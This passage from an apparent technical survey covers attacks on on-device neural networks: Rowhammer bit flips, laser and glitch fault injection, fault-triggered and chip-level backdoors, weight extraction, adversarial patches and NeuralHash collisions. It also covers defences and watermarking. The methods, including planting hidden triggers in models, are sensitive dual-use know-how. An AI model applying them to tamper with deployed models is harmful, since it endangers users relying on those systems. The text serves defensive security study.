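Graphics processors are vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards with GDDR6 memory, and it reduced model accuracy by up to 80%. According to *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, GPUHammer produced only eight bit flips. The article also describes three successors, one of which, GDDRHammer, produced an average of 129 flips in each memory bank of an RTX 6000. All three can give an ordinary user control of the whole computer. Two of them work only if a hardware check on the card's memory accesses is off, as it is by default on most computers. The third, GPUBreach, works even with the check on, by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver.

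Someone with that much control can overwrite a model, and the effect on its output can be precise. In a demonstration, the security firm Eclypsium altered weights in a server's memory through a support chip, without using faults. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The Rowhammer attacks targeted cards for desktop computers and workstations, so they don't show that Nvidia's Jetson boards have the same weakness.

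Bit flips can also prolong a model's output. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets the part of some language models that decides which sub-networks handle each token, to make the model generate text endlessly. On a phone, this would drain the battery.

### Lasers, glitches and pulses on small chips

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) sorts fault studies into simulations, FPGA prototypes and finished chips. Work on finished chips began with very simple ones. In the 2018 DeepLaser experiment, Breier and colleagues opened an ATmega328P microcontroller and used a laser to disrupt the activation functions running on it. Isakov and colleagues describe the result as flipped bits, while *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as skipped instructions. The attack needed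 between 5 and 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more units.

Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues attacked a 32-bit Cortex-M3 with a laser in 2021 and 2023. Hommes and colleagues explain that the laser acted while the processor loaded weights from flash, and that it could change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse. It could therefore turn a weight of 5 into −123. Aiming at the most important bits caused more errors with fewer faults, but an attacker has to know the weights to do this.

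A glitch that disrupts the program doesn't depend on the weights. In 2022 Fukuda and colleagues used a clock glitch on an 8-bit microcontroller to interrupt softmax, which gives a category with the score $z_k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

Suppose the door camera's scores are 1 for resident, 2 for courier and 4 for stranger. Softmax normally gives the stranger a probability of about 84%. The glitch ends the calculation after the first category, so the sum contains only *e*¹. The resident therefore gets *e*¹/*e*¹ = 100%, and the others stay at zero. In 2025 another team repeated the attack on a 32-bit Cortex-M4 and made the network assign every input to the first category.

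The attacker can't choose which category comes first, and a maker could put "stranger" there. A camera that needs only a label can also leave out softmax and pick the category with the highest score. This defence is incomplete, because Malik and colleagues (2025) used a clock glitch on an FPGA to make a network skip the correct category while picking the highest score.

Electromagnetic pulses have caused errors in more complex hardware. Bhasin and Picek attacked Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator, without knowing its internal design, and 21% of their pulses caused wrong answers. On a Cortex-M4, Gaine and colleagues found that one pulse could end a convolution early or corrupt a unit's constant. These attacks show that an attacker can cause errors without access to the model's weights, but an intruder who wants to pass as a resident needs the model to make that specific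 mistake.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

LATCH, an attack by Hommes and colleagues, produces a particular error by planting a backdoor in the model before the device goes into use. The backdoor responds to a hardware fault instead of a mark in the picture. The attacker first tests faults on a copy of the chip to find one that reliably changes one intermediate value, for example to 127. They then train or edit the network so that this value leads to the category they want. The value rarely or never appears there in normal use, so the network behaves as expected.

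The tests used two Cortex-M4 boards and small networks that recognised digits or everyday objects. When the fault produced the planned value, the network output the attacker's chosen category every time. Electromagnetic pulses produced that value in only 34.3% of attempts when they hit while the chip was copying the image, and in 13% when they hit a multiplication instruction, where the first success took a median of six attempts. Voltage glitches at some other points worked almost every time.

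The boards signalled when the target operation was starting. A real camera wouldn't do this, so an attacker would have to work out the timing from power or electromagnetic measurements. The same single-byte faults had no noticeable effect on networks without the backdoor.

Existing detectors were poor at finding the backdoor because they look for suspicious patterns in pictures. When the attackers put the trigger in the second layer of the object classifier, all four detectors missed it. One of the four could find such backdoors if it induced the fault during testing, but it then rejected nearly all normal pictures too.

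Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, can plant a backdoor in a model after it has been installed. Hommes and colleagues describe OneFlip (2025) as the first attack to backdoor a full-precision network this way with a single bit flip. The attacker needs access to the model's weights to choose which bit to flip. Most earlier attacks targeted quantised networks and needed up to about 100 flips.

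The table separates simulated flips from faults on hardware. Where a study did both, it gives the hardware result.

| Attack | Where the faults occurred | Weights needed first? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2019 | Simulation | No, for random flips in 32-bit networks | Large loss of accuracy |
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | Simulation | Yes | 13 flips reduced ResNet-18 to guessing |
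| DeepLaser, 2018 | ATmega328P, laser | No | Wrong answers from small networks |
| *DeepHammer*, 2020 | Computer memory, Rowhammer | Yes | Large loss of accuracy in quantised networks |
| Dumont and colleagues, 2021 and 2023 | Cortex-M3, laser | Yes, to aim at the most important bits | Wrong answers |
| Bhasin and Picek | Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, electromagnetic pulses | No | Wrong answers after 21% of pulses |
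| OneFlip, 2025 | Computer memory, Rowhammer | Yes | Backdoor from one flip |
| CoarseHammer, 2026 | Desktop computer, Rowhammer | No, only the architecture | Most of the tested networks reduced to guessing, or close to it |
| LATCH, 2026 | Two Cortex-M4 boards, pulses and voltage glitches | Yes, unless the attacker trained the model | Attacker's chosen category |

An intruder at the victim's door would have trouble using any of the physical attacks, because they would have to hold equipment close to the chip, usually inside the case, while the camera was classifying their picture. Someone who can do that can probably also cover the lens or remove the battery. Controlling the model's output would matter more if the camera also unlocked the door.

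### A backdoor split between the weights and the chip

A manufacturer could build the error into the chip, so that an attacker needs no equipment on site. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida. It is a supply-chain attack rather than fault injection, because the altered chip works as its malicious designer intended.

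The attacker changes the weights of at most three units so that these units produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. This alone doesn't change the network's answer. A hidden circuit in the chip detects the high values, and a second circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen category.

The simplest version of the attack succeeded on every triggered picture, and a version spread over several units succeeded in about 95% of cases. Without the altered chip, the changed network misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered pictures. Two widely used tools for checking models found nothing, because the wrong answers weren't in the model itself. Retraining the network and removing units from it didn't help either.

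The circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, according to standard design software. A buyer would find it hard to tell this increase from normal variation between chips. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, recommends inspecting finished chips and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

HAMLOCK's attacker needs access to both the model's weights and the chip's design or production. The attack is a realistic concern for a company that sends its model to an outside firm to build a custom chip. The door camera uses a standard microcontroller that STMicroelectronics sells to many companies, so a hidden circuit would have to work with a classifier that the circuit's designer had probably never seen.

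### Using faults to copy a model

A competitor can inject faults into their own camera, so they don't have the intruder's problem. If a laser forces a weight's top bit to 1 and the scores change, the bit must have been 0. If nothing changes, the bit was probably 1, although the weight may not matter for that picture. Hector and colleagues used this kind of laser fault to extract weights from a Cortex-M3 in 2024. In 2026, Mun and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses on an 8-bit microcontroller to recover weights and constants from a network's output layer.

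Breier and colleagues have also recovered weights by flipping their signs. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight *w* turns it into −*w*, so a final score that includes the product *wx* falls by 2*wx*. If *x* is 2 and the score falls by 1.2, the weight is 0.3. This doesn't work directly with 8-bit weights, because flipping the top bit always changes them by 128 steps, and the result shows only whether the weight was negative.

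Finding the door camera's weights one bit at a time could require up to 40 million successful faults. At ten faults a second, this would take about 46 days, even if every fault worked and the camera showed its scores. A competitor would probably do better to use one fault to get past the protection around the model.

In 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage glitch to gain full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the networks for the car's driver assistance. They extracted code and user data, and an attacker with the same control can copy the decrypted model from memory. They didn't use the glitch to make a network misread the road.

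### Error correction and checksums

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The usual type can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. This works well against occasional accidental errors, but *BARE-AI* (2026) warns that several flips close together can get past simple error-correcting codes. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that error correction slows these GPUs by about 10% and that the new attacks can still succeed, though more slowly. Error correction also can't help if a glitch makes the processor skip an instruction, because the memory still holds the right data.

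A checksum is a short number calculated from a group of weights. The device stores it somewhere safe and recalculates it later to see if anything has changed. For instance, the door camera could add up each group of 512 weights and keep the last 8 bits of each total, which would take about 10 KB for five million weights. If a weight changes from 5 to −123, the total changes by 128 and the new checksum no longer matches the stored one.

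An attacker who knows this scheme can flip the top bits of two weights in the same group. The total then changes by −256, 0 or 256, and its last 8 bits stay the same. A secret grouping makes such pairs harder to find. A cryptographic hash would detect all of these flips, but it takes more computation.

RADAR uses checksums to protect the top bits of 8-bit weights, because attackers who select which bits to flip almost always select those. Abumandour and colleagues point out that CoarseHammer bypasses this protection by attacking the 32-bit constants instead. It also bypasses NeuroPots, which adds decoy weights to attract bit flips. Most of these defences protect only the weights. The constants usually take up little space, so checking them as well should add little overhead.

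### Repeating the calculation

A device can detect faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues protected the step that copies the picture by loading each byte twice, adding a different random number each time and subtracting it again. The program compares the two results, saves the byte and reads it back. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none caused an undetected fault, though the true rate of undetected faults could still be as high as about 0.6%. An attacker who knows the method could try to cause the same error in both copies, but this test used only one fault at a time.

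Repeating every multiplication as a check would roughly double the computation. Checks on particular steps need less. To protect softmax, Fukuda and colleagues count how many times its loop runs. Checking that the probabilities add up to one would miss their own glitch, because it produces 100%, 0% and 0%, which still total 100%.

DeepDyve runs a smaller second network and repeats the main calculation if the two networks disagree. Abumandour and colleagues tested it with a second network half the size of the main one. Without an attack, it raised a false alarm on 9% of inputs. After 20 bit flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs but couldn't correct the outputs, because the repeated calculation used the same damaged constants. The device would have to reload the model from flash.

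### Tolerating faults and detecting glitches

A designer can also limit the damage one error can do. Hong and colleagues capped AlexNet's activations at 6, which cut the share of vulnerable 32-bit weights from 47% to 3%. Such limits often require the maker to retrain the network.

Networks trained to use 1-bit weights are harder to sabotage. In a study cited by Abumandour and colleagues, this training raised the average number of chosen bit flips needed to disable ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But such networks usually keep their constants at higher precision, so CoarseHammer can still attack them. Ranger, a defence that limits activations, left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six classifiers, because 8-bit activations already have similar limits and the faulty values stayed within them.

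Glitch sensors detect abnormal voltages or clock pulses and can reset the chip before it outputs a wrong answer. They protect the whole program, but a small electromagnetic pulse may affect a circuit without triggering the nearest sensor. Huckelberry and colleagues rate fault injection a medium-severity threat (5.7 out of 10) and doubt that the smallest microcontrollers have the resources for comprehensive protection. A maker who can't protect everything could start by protecting the most important steps, such as checking the model's signature and choosing the final category.

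The maker also has to decide how the device responds to an alarm. Shutting down a camera gives an intruder what they wanted, so the camera should alert the residents first, then restart and reload the model.

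## Does hiding the weights stop adversarial inputs?

An attacker can fool the door camera by changing what it sees, without injecting a fault. Knowing the weights makes this much easier, so encryption and TEEs make the attack harder. But attackers have also fooled models with the help of a related public model, the device's outputs or its electromagnetic emissions.

### How small changes add up

The simplest white-box attack is the gradient-sign method. The attacker calculates how the network's error *L* responds to each input value, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

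$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

A linear model with the score *w*·*x* + *b* shows why this works. Raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score moves by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0 when every change pushes it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, they typically move the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A classifier can therefore tolerate sensor noise well and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

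A deep network behaves like a linear model only over short distances, so iterated attacks take many small steps instead of one. They recalculate the gradient after each step and, if the picture has moved beyond the permitted distance, bring it back within the limit. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. An untargeted attack is enough for the intruder, because "resident" and "courier" both avoid an alert.

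### Attacking without the weights

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the picture on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the original. Suppose the weights in the linear example are all the same size and the substitute has the right sign for 80% of them. Then 800 changes push the score the right way and 200 push it the wrong way, so it moves by 0.6 instead of 1.0. The attacker can make up the difference by raising the change per input from 0.01 to about 0.017. If the substitute had only half the signs right, the changes would cancel out. Hiding the weights therefore forces the attacker to make larger changes, and how much larger depends on the substitute.

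A query attack uses the original model's answers. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) raises and lowers one input value by a small amount *h* and estimates the gradient from the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ means that only the *i*-th value changes. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so one complete gradient takes 301,056 queries, or more than eight hours at ten queries a second. Attackers save time by estimating only part of the gradient at each step. If the device returns only a label, they can use a boundary attack. It starts from a picture the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original in steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

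### The evidence from recovered models

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the success rates of 89.03% for white-box attacks and 10.23% for black-box attacks. TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for models on phones, runs a network but doesn't calculate gradients. The team's tool, REOM, rebuilds the model in PyTorch, which does. It converts 8-bit weights back to decimals using the step size and zero point in the model file. Existing tools could convert only 16 of 244 models from Android apps, while REOM converted 226. The other 18 used custom or outdated operations that REOM couldn't match.

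The two success rates, both for one ImageNet classifier, aren't directly comparable, because the black-box attack made changes 100 times larger. The gap is wider when the changes are the same size. With the smaller changes, the white-box attack succeeded 89.03% of the time and the black-box attack 4.56%. With the larger changes, the rates were 99.65% and 10.23%.

The researchers tested nine classifiers, chosen because suitable public pictures were available. With the smaller changes, the white-box attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on four of them and between 42% and 72% on another four. With the larger changes, it succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine, compared with between 2% and 41% for the black-box attack. Targeted attacks, which would matter if the camera also unlocked the door, succeeded at least 71% of the time with the larger changes and the recovered model, and at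 most 11% of the time with the same changes but without the model.

The larger changes are probably the better guide to real attacks. The smaller ones have a total length of 0.01 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 224×224 colour picture alters each value by less than a hundredth of one 8-bit brightness step, so saving the picture as an 8-bit file would erase it.

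The black-box attacker in this test still relied on the app's model file. They searched a public library for a model with similar structure and weights, then trained that model for the same task. Encrypting the file would have prevented that comparison. But the attacker didn't use the target's answers to improve the pictures, so 10.23% isn't an upper limit on what someone without the weights can do.

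### The public model behind an app

In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen attacked ten Android apps using similar public models as substitutes for the apps' own, and succeeded with all ten. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) improved the substitute. Its method compares the app's model with public ones to identify which one the developer started from and which layers the developer retrained, then trains a substitute from that same public model. The substitute only has to distinguish the category under attack from one other, preferably the one the app most often confuses it with.

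The researchers collected 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 53 that used adapted public models. The attack worked on 38 of these 53 apps (71.7%). In three apps they describe in detail, it fooled a skin-cancer classifier with 47 of 50 pictures, a traffic-sign classifier with 38 of 50 and a banknote classifier with 28 of 50. In controlled tests on models the researchers had built themselves, between 12% and 78% of pictures fooled the model.

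This attack begins by reading the weights from the app, so it doesn't show what happens when they are hidden. A more relevant result in the same paper comes from pictures that Huang and Chen prepared using only the public starting model, without the developer's changes. Between 4% and 34% of those succeeded. An attacker who couldn't read the file would still have to guess the starting model, but that may not be hard, because 24 of the 27 adapted image-recognition models in their collection came from MobileNet V1 or V2.

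If the door camera's maker adapted a public network, encryption hides the maker's changes, but the intruder can still use the original network as a substitute for the camera's model. Training the classifier from scratch would leave the intruder with a worse substitute, but it takes far more pictures.

### Recovering hidden scores with a probe

A device that reports only a label does not reveal the scores that ZOO needs. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Coqueret and colleagues recovered these scores by measuring the chip's emissions. They attacked an 8-bit network that recognised handwritten digits on an STM32F767 microcontroller.

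The researchers first recorded 1.9 million electromagnetic traces on a copy of the device, where they knew the scores, and trained a second network to recover the scores from the traces. Five traces were then enough to recover all ten scores for a new picture. They allowed up to 10,000 rounds of ZOO, so an attack could take 50,000 traces. An attacker can reuse the trained network on other models that run on the same chip with the same software.

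The paper reports a transfer rate of 100% for ZOO, compared with 56.61% for pictures prepared on a substitute model. ZOO's rate is 100% by definition, because it works on the target itself and every adversarial picture it finds has already fooled that target. The researchers note that ZOO sometimes finds none within 10,000 rounds. Its pictures also needed larger changes than the substitute's, with an average length of 7.54 against 5.80. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 7.54 is equivalent to changing every pixel in a small digit picture by about 27% of the brightness range. The researchers suspect that the 8-bit input made such large changes necessary.

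Leaving out softmax wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The leak the researchers analysed comes from softmax's search for the highest score, which a camera that reports only a label also has to do. The experiment used a signal to mark the start of this search, which a real camera wouldn't provide, but the researchers say the search is easy to recognise in the trace.

| Test | What the attacker had | Success |
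|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, larger changes | The recovered model | 96–100% of pictures |
| Same test | A similar public model, retrained for the task | 2–41% of pictures |
| Huang and Chen, controlled tests | The model file and its public starting model | 12–78% of pictures |
| Same tests | The public starting model only | 4–34% of pictures |
| Coqueret and colleagues, 2023 | A substitute with the target's architecture, trained on its labels | 57% of pictures |

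### Apple's NeuralHash

In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known child abuse images on users' devices before they reached its iCloud service. The on-device part, NeuralHash, was a network that turned each picture into a 96-bit code, or hash, to be compared with a database. Similar pictures were supposed to have similar hashes.

In August a developer found the network in an existing version of iOS and published a working reconstruction. Hours later, someone else claimed to have made a collision, which is two different pictures with the same hash, according to a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). A collision could make the system flag an innocent picture.

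Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, showed that this was repeatable. They extracted the network from a Mac and used its gradients to give harmless pictures the hashes of unrelated dog photographs, which stood in for the database. They succeeded with 90.81% of 10,000 pictures. Many of the changes were hard to see, though some left patches of colour. They could also change every picture's hash, usually with much smaller alterations.

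Hiding the weights would have made the collisions harder to produce, but the hash would still have been unreliable. The same researchers found that rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5% of its hash bits on average, and anyone can rotate a picture without knowing the weights.

Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't the final one. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple would act only after 30 matches, then check them with a second, private algorithm on its servers and have people review the results. These are reasonable defences against false matches that don't rely on keeping the device's model secret. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, still argued in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple hadn't considered how attackers would treat the system as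 a whole. The door camera's maker could also add a private check on a server, but the camera would then need a connection and have to send pictures out of the home.

### Fooling a camera at the door

REOM's tests altered the pixels of stored pictures. An intruder has to change a real scene, where distance, lighting and the angle of the camera alter every pixel. Attackers can deal with this by designing a printed patch that works under many conditions at once. They choose the patch *p* that causes the largest average error over *N* simulated views $t_1$ to $t_N$:

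$$\max_p\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L\big(f(A(x,p,t_j)),y\big)$$

*A* is the picture with the patch added as it would appear in that view. The patch can be obvious, because the residents have no reason to look if the camera doesn't report a stranger. It can cover part of a bag or jacket and be as bright as the printer allows.

The intruder can buy a camera and test printed patches on it. These tests include the effects of the lens and sensor, which a stolen copy of the model doesn't. But they are slow, so the weights would still help by narrowing down the designs worth printing. The intruder might also find that an ordinary courier's jacket works.

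Huckelberry and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as a physical attack and rate them 4.2 out of 10, but an attacker only has to stand in front of a door camera to carry one out.

### Why quantisation can look like a defence

Rounding can erase a small change or enlarge it. Suppose a network rounds values to the nearest 0.1 and an attacker adds 0.01. A value of 1.02 becomes 1.03, and both round to 1.0, so the change disappears. A value of 1.045 becomes 1.055, and the rounded value goes from 1.0 to 1.1, so the change grows tenfold.

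If the values are spread evenly between the rounding points, about one change in ten crosses to the next level. In the linear example, 100 of the 1,000 inputs would change by 0.1 each and move the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, the same as without rounding. But rounding removes most small changes if many values lie exactly on a rounding point, as in pictures of digits on a plain black background. Testing on such pictures can make a defence look better than it would on photographs.

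Rounding also interferes with the attacker's calculations. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A white-box attack that follows this gradient gets no useful direction, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same false security in defences that hide the gradient. The tester can avoid this mistake by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by preparing pictures on a full-precision version of the model, as REOM does. If a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the white-box test was probably faulty.

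In 2019 Bernhard and colleagues tested several attacks on quantised networks. Their tests showed that quantisation alone isn't a defence and affects some attacks more than others, according to Coqueret and colleagues' 2023 paper. Huckelberry and colleagues likewise conclude that quantised models are about as robust as full-precision ones. *David and Goliath*, the 2024 study by Costa and Pinto, tested ten attacks and six defences on three quantised networks for microcontrollers. It found that quantisation can weaken or amplify an attacker's changes, depending on their size. A maker should therefore test the exact 8-bit model it ships, using attacks that account for the rounding.

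### Robust training, filters and detectors

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training set, with their correct labels, and creates new ones as the network learns. If each picture takes ten attack steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation, because every step requires another gradient. The maker does this extra work once, on its own computers, and the finished network needs no more memory or energy than one trained without attacked pictures. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that suit microcontrollers, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues' summary of Huckelberry and colleagues' survey.

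The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, a camera taking 100 pictures a day would make ten mistakes a day instead of five, even if no attack ever happened. Tests by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018 showed that the protection is also partial. Training against small pixel changes doesn't prepare a network for a large printed patch, so the maker would have to include patches in the training.

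Input filters are meant to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the network, for example by blurring it or using fewer brightness levels. A simple filter needs little computation, but according to Huckelberry and colleagues, it is still an open question whether very small devices have the resources for the more effective ones. In *David and Goliath*, filters worked well against small changes and much less well against larger ones. An attacker who knows the filter can also include it in the gradient calculation. Blurring would do little against a patch the intruder designed to be readable from several metres away.

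Detectors look for signs of an attack instead of correcting the model's answer. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. At 100 captures a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal pictures raises 365 false alarms a year, perhaps without a single real attack. This is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a resident to look at the picture, but not if it locks the door.

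Huang and Chen suggest adapting several models from different public networks and taking a majority vote. Three 5 MB classifiers would fit in the external flash on Lee and colleagues' board, but the camera would need about three times as much energy for inference. A picture prepared on one model might not fool the other two, but an attacker who extracts all three can search for a picture that fools at least two of them. Huang and Chen also recommend encrypting the file that names the model's categories, because their attack uses those names to collect suitable pictures. That would slow down an attack on an obscure medical app, but an attacker can easily guess what a door camera recognises.

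### What a guarantee would cost

Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. If a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, receives that label, the answer can't change for any alteration shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

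σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the camera can only estimate *p* from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ of 0.5 and *p* of 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the intruder's patch covers 20×20 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by 0.5, the length of the change is √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17, which is 27 times *R*. The guarantee holds whether or not the attacker knows the weights, but it does not cover changes as large as this patch, which are the kind a door camera faces. Noise with σ of 0.5 also makes ordinary pictures much harder to classify.

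Energy use is another obstacle. Suppose inference accounts for a tenth of the energy the camera uses for each capture, and smoothing needs 1,000 noisy copies. By Lee and colleagues' formula, batteries that would otherwise last 381 days at 100 captures a day would last less than five days. The maker could smooth only unusual pictures, but an attacker could then try to make the picture look ordinary.

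### Preprocessing and battery attacks

A camera must resize each picture and convert its pixel values before the network can use them. Malware that changes this step can cause wrong answers without touching the model. Suppose a network expects values from −1 to 1, with medium grey at 0. If altered code sends values from 0 to 1, medium grey arrives as 0.5 and the network receives a washed-out version of every picture. Sang and colleagues studied attacks on preprocessing in 2023.

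Hiding the weights or checking the model file doesn't stop this attack, because it changes the preprocessing and leaves the model intact. The device has to check the preprocessing code too, which VECODI can do if the maker includes that code in the proof attached to each result. Malware that can change the final answer doesn't need to tamper with the preprocessing, so the attack is most useful when a TEE protects the model and its output but receives the prepared picture from unprotected software.

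Resizing can create a weakness even without malware. A crude method that shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height may keep only one pixel in 16. An attacker who supplies the file can alter just those pixels, about 6% of the total, and control the network's entire input. Averaging neighbouring pixels prevents this and needs little computation. The attack is a bigger risk for an app that accepts uploaded pictures than for a camera, because someone in front of a camera can't control individual pixels.

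Some adversarial inputs are designed to waste energy rather than cause a wrong answer. They work on networks whose running time depends on the input, such as those that stop early when their confidence is high. Suppose 80% of pictures leave such a network after a fifth of the computation and the rest need all of it. The average computation per picture is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36% of a full run. An attacker whose pictures keep the network's confidence low forces a full run every time, which uses about 2.8 times as much energy for inference. The attacker can find such pictures without the weights by measuring how long the device takes to respond to each one.

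The maker can avoid this by using a network with a fixed running time, but that uses more energy on every picture. If the maker keeps the early stop, it can set a daily energy budget and run only the first part of the network once the camera has used it up. The camera would then be less accurate for the rest of the day, so an intruder could deliberately drain the budget before approaching the door.

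## Can a watermark prove that a model was stolen?

Suppose the door camera's maker buys a competitor's camera and suspects that it contains a copy of the maker's classifier. The competitor says it trained its own. If the maker hid a watermark in the classifier before selling its cameras, finding the same mark in the competitor's network would be strong evidence of copying, because a separately trained network is very unlikely to contain it. But the mark has to survive the theft, and the maker needs a way to read it from the competitor's product.

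A fingerprint can serve the same purpose without any change to the model, because it is a distinguishing property the model already has, such as how it labels certain difficult pictures. Attestation protects the maker's own cameras but can't expose a copy in a competitor's camera, because the competitor decides what that camera checks.

### Bits hidden in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one convolutional layer. They average the layer's filters, which gives the same list of numbers *w* whatever order the filters are in. The owner also draws a secret table of random numbers *X*, with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each averaged weight by the matching number in row *j*, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

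$$b_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}w_i \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the averaged weights are (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and one row of *X* is (−1, 1, 0.5). The total is −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the bit is 0. To get a 1, the owner can change the weights to (0.15, −0.05, 0.425), which raises the total to 0.0125. No weight changes by more than 0.05, and in a real layer, with hundreds of averaged weights, each can change by less.

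The owner makes these changes during training, by adding a term to the error that training reduces:

$$E = E_0 - \lambda\sum_j \big[b_j \ln y_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-y_j)\big]$$

$E_0$ is the network's ordinary error, $y_j$ is the total for bit *j* converted to a number between 0 and 1, and λ controls how strongly training favours the mark. The added term is large when a total has the wrong sign, so training pushes the weights towards values that give the totals the right signs while the network learns its task.

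On a standard set of small colour photographs, a network with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of test pictures, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Editing the weights of a finished network directly raised the error to 10.57%, even in the mildest setting that made every bit readable. An owner with a finished model can instead train it a little further with the added term. In one test, the error was 7.70% after this training, compared with 7.66% after the same extra training without a mark.

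Uchida and colleagues didn't test quantisation because they expected it to do less damage than pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Some arithmetic supports this expectation, since each of the 576 averages in their layer covers 64 filters and most rounding errors cancel out. With the door camera's step size of 0.005, rounding would typically change a bit's total by only about 0.004, which is enough to change the bit only if the total was already very close to zero.

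### Secret pictures with unlikely answers

Reading that mark requires the suspect model's weights. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put the mark in the model's behaviour instead, so the owner only needs to query the model. They trained classifiers on the usual images plus 100 abstract ones, each with a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile".

The marked networks gave the chosen label for all 100 images. An unmarked network with ten categories did so for 7%, and one with a hundred categories for 1%. The mark hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. With ten categories, accuracy was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without it. With a hundred, it was 73.67% with the mark and 74.01% without it.

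The owner proves the claim with a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the images and labels without revealing them. The owner publishes it before examining the suspect model. In a dispute, the owner shows the images to a judge, who checks them against the commitment and runs the suspect model on them.

Once the owner has revealed the secret images to a judge, they can't be relied on again, because a competitor who has seen them can retrain its copy to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues point out that the key to a watermark in the weights has the same weakness. The owner can prepare several sets of images and reveal one at a time, but a network can memorise only so many odd images before its accuracy drops. Their paper also sketches a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the judge without revealing the images.

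This type of mark is a backdoor that the owner added deliberately. If the door camera labels some secret image "resident", an intruder who learns the image could pass as a resident by holding it up to the lens. The maker could label every secret image "stranger" instead, so that the worst result is a false alarm, but the mark would then be weaker evidence of theft, because an honest competitor's camera might also label most abstract images "stranger".

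### How likely an innocent match is

A mark rarely survives perfectly, so the owner has to decide how many matching bits are enough. If each bit of an unrelated model matches with a probability of one half, like a coin toss, the chance that at least *k* of *n* bits match is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.5^{\,n}$$

*P* is about 2.8 in 10 billion for at least 56 matching bits out of 64. A supplier that gives each of 80 customers a different mark would test a leaked copy against all 80 marks, which raises the chance of a false match, but only to about 2 in 100 million.

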